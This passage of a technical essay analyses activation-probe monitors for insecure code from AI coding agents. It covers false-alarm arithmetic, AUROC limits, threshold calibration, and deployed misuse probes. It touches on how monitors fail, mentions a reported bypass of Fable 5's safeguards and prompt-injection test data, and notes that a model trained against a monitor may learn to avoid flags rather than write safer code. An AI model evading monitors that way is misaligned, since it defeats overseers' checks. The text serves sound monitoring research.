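Several of the intrusion detectors whose results he compared had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for his installation. Activation monitors have an easier task, because insecure code is far more common than intrusions were in his example. At a 1% base rate, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is more than 400 times higher than his.

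Making half the alarms correct may not be enough, though. Axelsson cites research suggesting that most people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. Few of the Microsoft developers surveyed earlier would accept even one false warning in five.

### What an alarm is worth

Whether an alarm is worth examining also depends on costs. If $C$ is the cost of examining an alarm and $L$ is the loss a team avoids by catching a real flaw, examining it pays when

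$$\text{precision} \times L > C$$

Suppose an examination takes 20 minutes, the Tencent employees' estimate for a false warning, and a developer's time costs $100 an hour. Each alarm then costs about $33. If catching a flaw saves $1,000, precision has to be above 3.3%. REVA's alarms would fail that test at a 1% base rate and pass it at 10%. If a flaw costs $10,000, they would pass at 1% too. (The hourly rate and the losses are invented.)

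But a monitor can pass this test and still not be useful. Suppose 1% of changes are vulnerable, examining a change costs $33, and a missed flaw costs $10,000. Examining a change is then worthwhile whenever its chance of being vulnerable is above 0.33%. Even the changes REVA didn't flag have a 0.7% chance, so the team should examine every change and doesn't need the monitor. With the same base rate and examination cost, REVA would help the team decide what to examine only if a flaw cost between about $2,200 and $5,000. Below that range, even flagged changes aren't worth examining, and above it, the team should examine every change.

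A monitor with the same detection rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.61% would be useful over a much wider range of flaw costs. Half of its alarms would be correct, and only 0.4% of the unflagged changes would be vulnerable, so its alarms would affect the decision for any flaw costing between about $70 and $8,200.

The loss avoided is usually smaller than the cost of a break-in, because many flaws are never exploited and later tests catch others. Developers checking an alarm may also miss the flaw, and if they find only half of the real flaws behind the alarms, the required precision doubles. This is a particular problem for a basic activation monitor, because its alarms come without an explanation.

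The cost rule also assumes that people keep examining alarms carefully. At 3.3% precision, a developer would check about 29 false alarms for each correct one. Axelsson argues that low precision would soon teach a security officer to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. A monitor whose alarms are checked by people therefore needs higher precision than the cost rule implies.

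### When an alarm only starts a second check

A false alarm costs much less if the alarm sends the code to an AI reviewer. In Lbath and Amini's tests, the agentic detectors cost between 1 and 31 cents per function. If catching a flaw saves $1,000, a reliable 31-cent check is worth running even when the chance of a flaw is just 0.03%. REVA's alarms are correct far more often than that at all three base rates.

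But the second check also raises false alarms, which people have to deal with. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, their $d/f$ ratios multiply. For half of the final alarms to be correct at a 1% base rate, the combined ratio has to be 99. REVA's ratio is 1.5, so the second check needs a ratio of 66.

The AI reviewers tested on pairs of functions fall far short of that. When Cichoń and Dmitruk asked GPT-5.2 whether functions were vulnerable, it flagged 93% of the vulnerable ones and 84% of the fixed ones, a ratio of 1.1. Running it after REVA would raise precision only from 1.5% to about 1.7%. Pinzger and colleagues' agent, running on Opus 5.5, had a ratio of 1.7, which would raise precision to 2.6%. Both might do better on ordinary safe code than on fixed functions.

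Even these estimates may be optimistic, because detectors often make the same mistakes. When Lbath and Amini combined REVA's results from two language models, accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 60.7%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 40.0% to 39.3%.

A check that tries to exploit each flagged flaw could do much better. Suppose it confirms half of the real flaws REVA flags and one in 200 of its false alarms. At a 1% base rate, 60% of the final alarms would be correct, but the two stages together would catch only 30% of the flaws.

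In this arrangement, the monitor is mainly used to decide which changes can skip the exploit check, so misses matter more than false alarms. REVA would let about 60% of changes skip it, including 40% of the vulnerable ones. If catching a flaw saves $1,000, running the exploit check on the skipped changes too would save more than $3 per change. The team should run it on every change unless it costs more than that or takes too long. Time could be the main constraint, since one of the agentic detectors took more than an hour and a half per function with one model.

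A monitor that caught 95% of the vulnerable changes would be a much better filter, even with REVA's false-alarm rate of 40%. It would still let about 59% of all changes skip the second check, but only 5% of the vulnerable ones.

Lbath and Amini plan to build a system of this kind, with a threshold that depends on the project and the function. It would send only high-risk functions to an agentic detector or to a check that tries to prove the vulnerability. They will consider the system successful if it finds more vulnerabilities than the agentic detector alone with the same number of resource-intensive checks.

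### Misses at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%

When alarms go straight to people, the most useful test result is the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this, the Vulnerability Detection Score, along with the PrimeVul dataset. The score is the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when its threshold keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 0.5%. A lower score is better, and random guessing would score about 99.5%.

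Five open language models fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities missed between 88.8% and 91.5% of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's full test set. That set contains 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones, rather than only matched pairs. Fine-tuning adjusted the models' own parameters instead of training a separate probe.

The best of them, CodeBERT, would therefore catch about 78 flaws in the test set and raise at most 126 false alarms, so about 38% of its alarms would be correct. With the same error rates, that share would be 18% if the base rate of flaws were 1% and 71% if it were 10%. A developer could take such alarms fairly seriously in security-sensitive work, but CodeBERT would catch only about one flaw in nine.

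At its ordinary threshold, CodeBERT classified 96.9% of the functions correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would get 97.3%.

These models may rely partly on very simple properties of code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on only 23 measurements of each function, such as the number of loops and `goto` statements. The classifier's F1 score on PrimeVul was 0.20, while five fine-tuned language models scored between 0.17 and 0.21. The general-purpose model GPT-4o scored 0.05, only slightly better than random guessing at 0.04.

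The best recent Vulnerability Detection Score comes from a small model built to detect vulnerabilities. *White-Basilisk* (Lamprou, Shevtsov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model missed 72.4% of vulnerable samples with its false positive rate capped at 0.5%. At that cap, 36% of its flags would be correct if 1% of samples were vulnerable, and 86% if 10% were.

That result isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Lamprou and colleagues chose the best version of their model using PrimeVul's test functions and scored it on the validation functions, the reverse of usual practice. They also describe the score only as the share of vulnerable functions missed. Their reported accuracy and F1 score imply that the model, at its ordinary threshold, missed about 72% of the vulnerable functions and flagged nearly 2% of the safe ones. The 72.4% may therefore have been measured at that looser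 threshold, in which case precision at a 1% base rate would be about 13%.

None of these detectors is an activation monitor. Lbath and Amini report REVA's error rates at only one threshold, so their results don't show how many flaws it would catch at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

### Why AUROC doesn't answer the question

Researchers often report only a probe's AUROC, but two probes with the same AUROC can be very different in use. Imagine a test with 50 vulnerable functions and 1,000 safe ones:

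- The first probe scores every vulnerable function above 920 of the safe ones and below the other 80. Its AUROC is 0.92, but it catches nothing until it also flags at least 80 safe functions.
- The second probe scores 42 of the vulnerable functions above every safe one, and the other eight in the middle of the safe ones. Its AUROC is also 0.92, but it can catch 84% of the flaws without a single false alarm.

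If the scores of safe and vulnerable functions follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC a monitor needs can be roughly estimated. When 1% of functions are vulnerable, a monitor that catches 60% of the flaws would need an AUROC of about 0.975 for half its alarms to be correct, which means a false-alarm rate of 0.61%. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, it would need about 0.993. When 10% of functions are vulnerable, it would need about 0.89 for half to be correct and 0.97 for nine in ten.

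By the same conversion, Wiryadi's best probe, which had an AUROC of 0.85 on familiar types of flaw, would catch about 15% of those flaws at a false-alarm rate of 0.61%. Melo and colleagues' best result on single functions, an AUROC of 0.648, would correspond to catching about 2%.

Gao's audit of activation monitors shows that real scores can be far from bell curves. In the experiment with planted instructions described earlier, the agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and attempted each case up to ten times.

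The bell-curve conversion predicts that the monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 will have a detection rate of about 64% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But with its threshold set at a level meant to keep false alarms to 5%, the monitor caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. Part of the gap arises because Gao's AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate and threshold apply to whole cases, so the threshold has to be high enough to allow for all of a case's safe attempts.

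This was a secondary monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request. The primary one used only the last token and caught 2 of the 38 cases at the 5% setting. At the 10% setting it caught 20 but raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), almost twice the intended rate. If the test cases had been like the ones used to set the threshold, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

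In the same audit, activation monitors did much better at recognizing high-stakes requests. A monitor that combined activations with features of the text caught 64% of them at the 5% setting and flagged only 0.7% of other requests. If a monitor for insecure code achieved those rates, about half its alarms would be correct at a 1% base rate. The test included only a few hundred other requests, so the actual false-alarm rate could be a few times higher. High-stakes requests are probably also easier to recognize than a missing check in a function. Still, the result suggests that activation monitors can reach the required accuracy on some tasks.

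A probe with a higher AUROC can produce worse alarms. Gao trained a monitor to predict when a chatbot will refuse a request, with a focus on low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. The improvement wasn't reliable, since a version trained for the 5% setting caught only 57%, down from 72%.

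A detector's AUROC can also reflect something other than its ability to find flaws. Bian and colleagues ranked PrimeVul's functions by length alone and got an AUROC about as high as CodeBERT's, because longer functions are more often vulnerable.

CodeBERT raised no alarm about a vulnerable function from the operating system SerenityOS, but did raise one after the developers had added the missing checks. Adding comments of the same length to the vulnerable version also triggered an alarm. If an agent responded to an alarm from a detector that reacts to added length by adding a check, the score could go up, and the agent might keep editing code that was already safe. Probes trained on pairs may have the opposite bias, since Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes gave lower scores to functions with added code.

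### Many checks in one task

A monitor usually checks an agent's work more than once, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a safe task involves $n$ independent checks, each with false-alarm rate $f$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 40% for ten checks, as mentioned earlier, and 64% for twenty. If the checks aren't independent, the chance can be anywhere from 5%, when the same tasks set off every alarm, to the sum of the separate rates, up to 100%. False alarms probably overlap a good deal in practice, especially when a monitor rechecks a function after a small edit.

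The base rates of 1%, 10% and 50% apply to whole changes or tasks, while most probes score single functions. Suppose a change contains 20 functions and false alarms are independent across them. At a 1% base rate, where the false-alarm limit is 0.61% per change, a monitor could flag only about one safe function in 3,300. At a 10% base rate, where the limit is 6.7%, it could flag about one in 290. With REVA's false-alarm rate of 40% per function, practically every safe change of that size would trigger at least one alarm.

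A larger code change also gives the monitor more chances to catch a flaw, but many of the extra alarms would point to the wrong function. A developer might check that function, find nothing wrong and approve the change.

A monitor on a writer model could make many more checks, because it can score every token as the model produces it. The median function in REVA's prompts had 601 tokens. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, the monitor would flag about 6% of safe functions of that length. The real figure would probably be lower because neighboring tokens have similar activations, but a team would need to measure false alarms per task to find out.

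Raising the threshold to compensate makes the monitor miss more unsafe cases. When Gao counted only one attempt per case, a monitor that combined activations with text features caught 2 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. With ten attempts per case and a new threshold, it caught 1 of 38. These numbers are small, but the detection rate fell, as we would expect from the arithmetic.

### How many safe examples a threshold needs

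To set a threshold, a team needs examples of safe code that played no part in training the probe. The strictest choice is to raise an alarm only for scores above the highest score among $m$ safe examples. This could still allow too many false alarms if all the examples happened to have low scores. If the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, the chance that all $m$ examples miss the top $\alpha$ of safe scores is $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping that chance to at most $\delta$ requires

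$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), Gao calculates that a team needs at least 59 independent safe examples for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 29 for 10%. One of his experiments had only 23, so the monitor had no valid threshold and raised no alarms. He reports this as an abstention because the monitor would otherwise appear to have a perfect false-alarm rate.

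The stricter limits for insecure code require many more examples:

| Base rate | Precision wanted | Highest false-alarm rate | Safe examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half correct | 6.7% | 44 |
| 10% | Nine in ten correct | 0.74% | 403 |
| 1% | Half correct | 0.61% | 493 |
| 1% | Nine in ten correct | 0.067% | 4,448 |

These are minimums, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch many flaws. With the minimum number, the highest-scoring safe example sets the threshold, and if its score is unusually high, the monitor may miss almost everything. With more examples, a team can ignore the most extreme ones. Gao had 100 safe examples in the experiment with planted instructions, so he could use the second-highest score for the 5% setting and the fifth-highest for the 10% setting.

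A small test can also make a false-alarm rate look better than it is. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Semgrep had 100% precision, but the published figures imply that it flagged just one function. The test had about 260 safe functions, so even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.1%. That is almost twice the highest rate at which half of the alarms would be correct, given a 1% base rate.

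The examples also have to be independent and similar to the code the monitor will check. Ten functions from the same change may provide little more information than one. A team can't use 493 recent changes from its agent unchecked, because at a 1% base rate about five of them would be vulnerable. If the monitor worked well, those five would get some of the highest scores and push the threshold up, causing the monitor to miss similar flaws later. Someone would have to find and remove them first, ideally starting with the highest-scoring changes.

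## Who could run such a monitor, and what would keep it accurate?

Only the company that runs a closed model can monitor its activations while it writes code. Anyone else would have to run the finished code through an open-weight model and monitor that model's activations. Anthropic and Google already run activation monitors on their own models, in one case with very few false alarms, but they use these monitors to catch people misusing the models. A monitor for insecure code would need regular work to stay accurate, because activation probes often do much worse on unfamiliar data and need refitting whenever the underlying model changes.

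### Who can read the activations

The most widely used coding agents run on closed models, so when Claude writes code for a bank, Anthropic could run a probe on its activations but the bank could not.

A team without access to the writer model has two other options:

| | Probe on a closed writer model | Probe on an open-weight reader model | Probe on an open-weight writer model |
|---|---|---|---|
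| Who can run it | The model's developer | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone who hosts the agent's model |
| Code it covers | Only that model's | Any code, including people's | Only that model's |
| Extra computing | Almost none | A full pass through the reader | Almost none |
| Who decides when the model changes | The developer | The team | The team |

A probe needs far less computing than a separate model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, compares the two using Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. A linear probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model over the same token needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. A reader model can still be affordable, since REVA takes about a second and costs about a tenth of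 a cent per function.

If the writer model is closed, customers would depend on its developer to build the monitor, choose which flaws it covers and set its threshold. A team that used agents from three companies would need three monitors, and their scores would not be comparable. A reader model lets the team control all of this and keep the code on its own machines. But the reader may be weaker than the agent it checks, and it usually has less context.

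*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study of detectors for malicious prompts, mentions another workaround for closed models. Researchers could use activations to develop a detector, then train an ordinary text classifier to imitate it. The classifier would work on any code, but it would not be an activation monitor.

Developers of closed models can also sell security checks without exposing activations. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

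### Probes that Anthropic and Google already use

The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It works in two stages:

1. A linear probe scores Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout every exchange.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's.

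Anthropic tried this on real traffic for a month, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. The full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. At that threshold, the probe alone would have blocked far too many conversations.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper gives it as a share of all traffic, which would include any correct alarms. The difference matters little here because nearly all the traffic was presumably harmless, so the false-alarm rate can't have been much above 0.05%. That would meet the strictest limit calculated earlier for insecure code, 0.067%. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

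A month of traffic can't show how many harmful exchanges the system missed. To look for misses, testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that worked on most of the eight target questions and none that worked on all of them.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

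Google's probes for cyberattack requests are a more useful comparison for insecure code, because they have to ignore both ordinary programming and legitimate security work. Kramár and colleagues compared many designs, including these three:

| | Plain linear probe | Probe chosen for further tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
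| Harmless security requests flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

When an input contains hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, a short harmful request hardly changes the plain probe's average. The chosen probe instead takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighboring tokens. Relying on peaks can cause false alarms, because a longer input offers more chances for a high score. One such design flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. Coding agents read many files during a task, so a monitor on a writer model would also have to handle long inputs.

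If 1% of the code were insecure and a monitor had the chosen probe's error rates on short attacks and ordinary coding requests, 57% of its alarms would be correct. With the probe's higher false-alarm rate on harmless security requests, only 12% would be. Safe code that handles passwords, database queries or file paths may well trigger false alarms at a rate closer to the higher one.

Google's researchers also combined a probe with a slower check, but differently from Anthropic. They accepted the probe's result when its score was very high or very low, and sent the uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using Flash for everything, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

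In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced that Anthropic was introducing probes to detect cyber misuse alongside Claude Opus 4.6. They gave no error rates, but warned that blocking suspicious traffic in real time would cause friction for legitimate research and some defensive work.

### Detecting misuse is a different task

All these monitors detect harmful requests or answers, not flaws in code. A request for help with an attack usually shows signs of its purpose in the text. The request that led to `find_account` was innocent, and the only suspicious part of the answer was the way it built a query.

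If a misuse monitor flagged `find_account`, that would be a false positive by the monitor's own standards. Anthropic lists secure coding, debugging and fixing simple or known vulnerabilities among the benign uses that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should not block.

The deployed systems show that a company can run a probe on all of a large model's traffic at little cost, and that using two stages can make false alarms very rare. They provide no evidence that activations contain a signal of insecure code as clear as the signals those systems detect. The weak results on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions suggest that it is much fainter.

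Even for harmful requests, a probe may add little to what the model's behavior already shows. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares detectors at the same false-alarm rate and reaches the conclusion in its title. The behaviors it considers include how likely a model is to begin its answer with a refusal. This objection is weaker for insecure code, because a model doesn't refuse when it makes an honest mistake. The comparable test is to ask the model whether the code is vulnerable, and probes have generally done better than that.

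### Unfamiliar data

Fomin's study shows how misleading a test on familiar data can be. It used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Some contained attacks, such as instructions hidden in an email that an AI agent would read, and others contained harmless text. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four open-weight models and tested them in two ways. In the usual test, the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. In the stricter one, he left out a whole dataset, trained on the rest, tested on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset. (He merged two similar datasets first.)

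With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one. This means the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt scored above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For the other three models, the AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

The probes could do well on the usual test by recognizing where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so identifying the dataset often gave the right answer. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from Llama's raw activations was right 89% of the time.

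Researchers who train probes on vulnerable functions and their fixes avoid this shortcut, since each dataset is half vulnerable and half safe. But a probe trained on balanced data can still learn patterns that separate the two classes in one dataset and not in another, such as a tendency to fix flaws by adding a check. One of Fomin's datasets was also half malicious, and the probe's accuracy on it fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when none of its prompts were in the training data.

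The results also depended heavily on the model, so a good result with one reader model is weak evidence about another. One dataset consists of malicious instructions planted in the output of an agent's tools. When Fomin left it out of training, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of these attacks, while the probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

False alarm rates varied just as much. At the same threshold, the Llama probe flagged 0.4% of the prompts in one harmless dataset and 17.4% of the Enron emails in another. If code behaves similarly, a threshold that gives one team a few false alarms a week could give another team dozens a day. Each team would have to set the threshold using its own safe code and recheck it when that code changes.

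Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight. The best one raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 0.7 percentage points. Removing the directions in the activations that identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, apparently because those directions overlapped with the ones that identified attacks. Something similar could happen if a team tried to remove the effect of programming language from a vulnerability probe.

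A prompted language model's results also depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. When Fomin asked Llama to judge prompts using four wordings of the instructions, it caught between 11% and 93% of the hidden instructions and flagged between 1.4% and 18.9% of the harmless prompts. Users of a probe can at least choose a point between these extremes by moving a threshold.

For insecure code, the equivalent of a missing dataset could be a new programming language, a new type of flaw or a new agent. Wiryadi's preliminary failure on C and C++ flaws suggests that a team adopting a second language should test its monitor on that language before relying on it.

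### When the model changes

A probe's weights apply only to the model it was trained on. The fifth number in a token's list may rise with risky code in one model but track something unrelated in another. The list may also have a different length. After a model update, someone has to run the labeled examples through the new model, record the activations, choose a layer, fit the probe and set the threshold again.

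New models come out often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and published the system card for its successor, Fable 5.1, twelve weeks later. A smaller update that keeps the same design would also change the activations, perhaps only slightly, so the old probe might keep producing plausible scores while becoming less accurate.

Fitting a linear probe is the easy part, and takes minutes once the activations are available. Labeled examples are harder to get, and how many a team can reuse depends on which model it monitors:

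- A probe on a reader model can use the same vulnerable and fixed functions again, because only the model reading them has changed.
- A probe on a writer model ideally learns from that model's own mistakes. A new model makes different ones, so someone has to collect new code from it and find out which parts are vulnerable, preferably by running attacks.

A team with a reader can also postpone the work by keeping the same open-weight model for years, since the probe will give the same code the same score. But the code will change as the agents that write it improve, and an old reader may not have been trained on new libraries.

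Training a model to score well on a monitor can make the monitor less reliable, because the model may learn to avoid being flagged without writing safer code.

### Correcting a rule and retraining a classifier

Static analyzers need upkeep too. Someone has to add each new library's sources, sinks and sanitizers to the rules, and each new language needs its own parser and rules. But the rules still work after a switch to a different coding agent, because the analyzer examines only the code.

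Individual rules are also easier to correct than a probe. When PMD gave a false warning because it didn't recognize `nonNull()`, its developers could add that function to the rule without changing warnings from other rules. A probe has no such entry to edit. Its developers can add examples and retrain it, but that may change the score of every function it checks.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 find vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Within about three weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

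Retraining can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a revision that took several weeks. The company rewrote the rules that define which biology requests are allowed, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests rerouted from Fable 5 to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Neither announcement says whether the classifier reads activations, but a probe is also trained on labeled examples, so correcting it would involve much of the same work.

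The trade-off is clearest with new types of flaw. A security engineer who understands a new flaw can write a rule for it from a single example, though the rule may be too simple. A probe needs perhaps 50 to 150 examples, going by the small training sets described earlier, and that many may not exist yet. But a probe might catch some cases of a new flaw before anyone has described it, which a rule can do only if the flaw matches an existing pattern.

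### Acting on a score that names no line or reason

Anthropic's systems don't need to explain each alarm, because software responds to it. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, for example, the system passes the request to a less capable model, and nobody has to find out which words caused the alarm. But a developer who receives a score of 0.89 for `find_account` has to find the flaw before fixing it.

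An agent can rewrite flagged code without being told why it was flagged. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are insecure, and a monitor with REVA's error rates checks 1,000 of them. It flags 60 of the 100 insecure changes and 360 of the 900 safe ones. If the agent rewrites all 420 and again makes 10% of them insecure, 42 of the new versions are insecure, as are the 40 changes the monitor missed. Redoing 42% of the changes therefore reduces the insecure share only from 10% to 8.2%.

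With a false-alarm rate of 0.61% and the same detection rate, the agent would rewrite only about 65 changes, and the insecure share would fall to 4.7%. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because an agent that makes a mistake is likely to repeat it on the same task.

A monitor could also give a developer a rough location. Cunningham and colleagues' probe produces a score at every token, although its training labels apply only to whole exchanges. During training, they average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position $t$ by

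$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score before conversion to a probability, and $\tau$ is a setting, here 1. A position with a score of 3 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a score of 0. The training therefore concentrates on the most suspicious part of an exchange, and the probe can treat a harmless beginning as harmless even if the exchange later becomes harmful.

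Labels for code have the same limitation, since they usually mark a whole function as vulnerable even if only one line is at fault. The score of a probe trained this way might jump near line 3 of `find_account`, and 16 tokens is about the length of a line. But Cunningham and colleagues use the scores to decide when to intervene, not to locate anything. A missing check would be harder to locate, because the line that should be there has no tokens to score.

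Fomin also tried to explain the alarms, using features from a sparse autoencoder. The usual measure of a feature's contribution to an alarm is its activity times its weight in the classifier. Fomin multiplies this by the smallest fraction of the weight that remains when any one dataset is left out of training. For example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 would usually contribute 3. If its weight falls as low as 0.3 when one dataset is left out, the fraction is 0.2 and the contribution shrinks to 0.6. This makes a feature that mostly identifies one dataset less likely to appear in the explanation.

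Fomin judged that 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama 3.1 8B depended too much on a particular dataset. The feature-based classifier was also less accurate than the plain probe on unfamiliar data (AUROC 0.838 versus 0.912), although it was more accurate than the probe on Gemma 3 27B. Fomin has not yet tested whether people find the explanations useful.

A feature labeled "SQL query built from text" would show a developer what to look for in `find_account`, but Bandit already reports that reason, along with the line number. Feature labels would be more valuable for flaws that no rule describes, though those labels would also be the hardest to verify.
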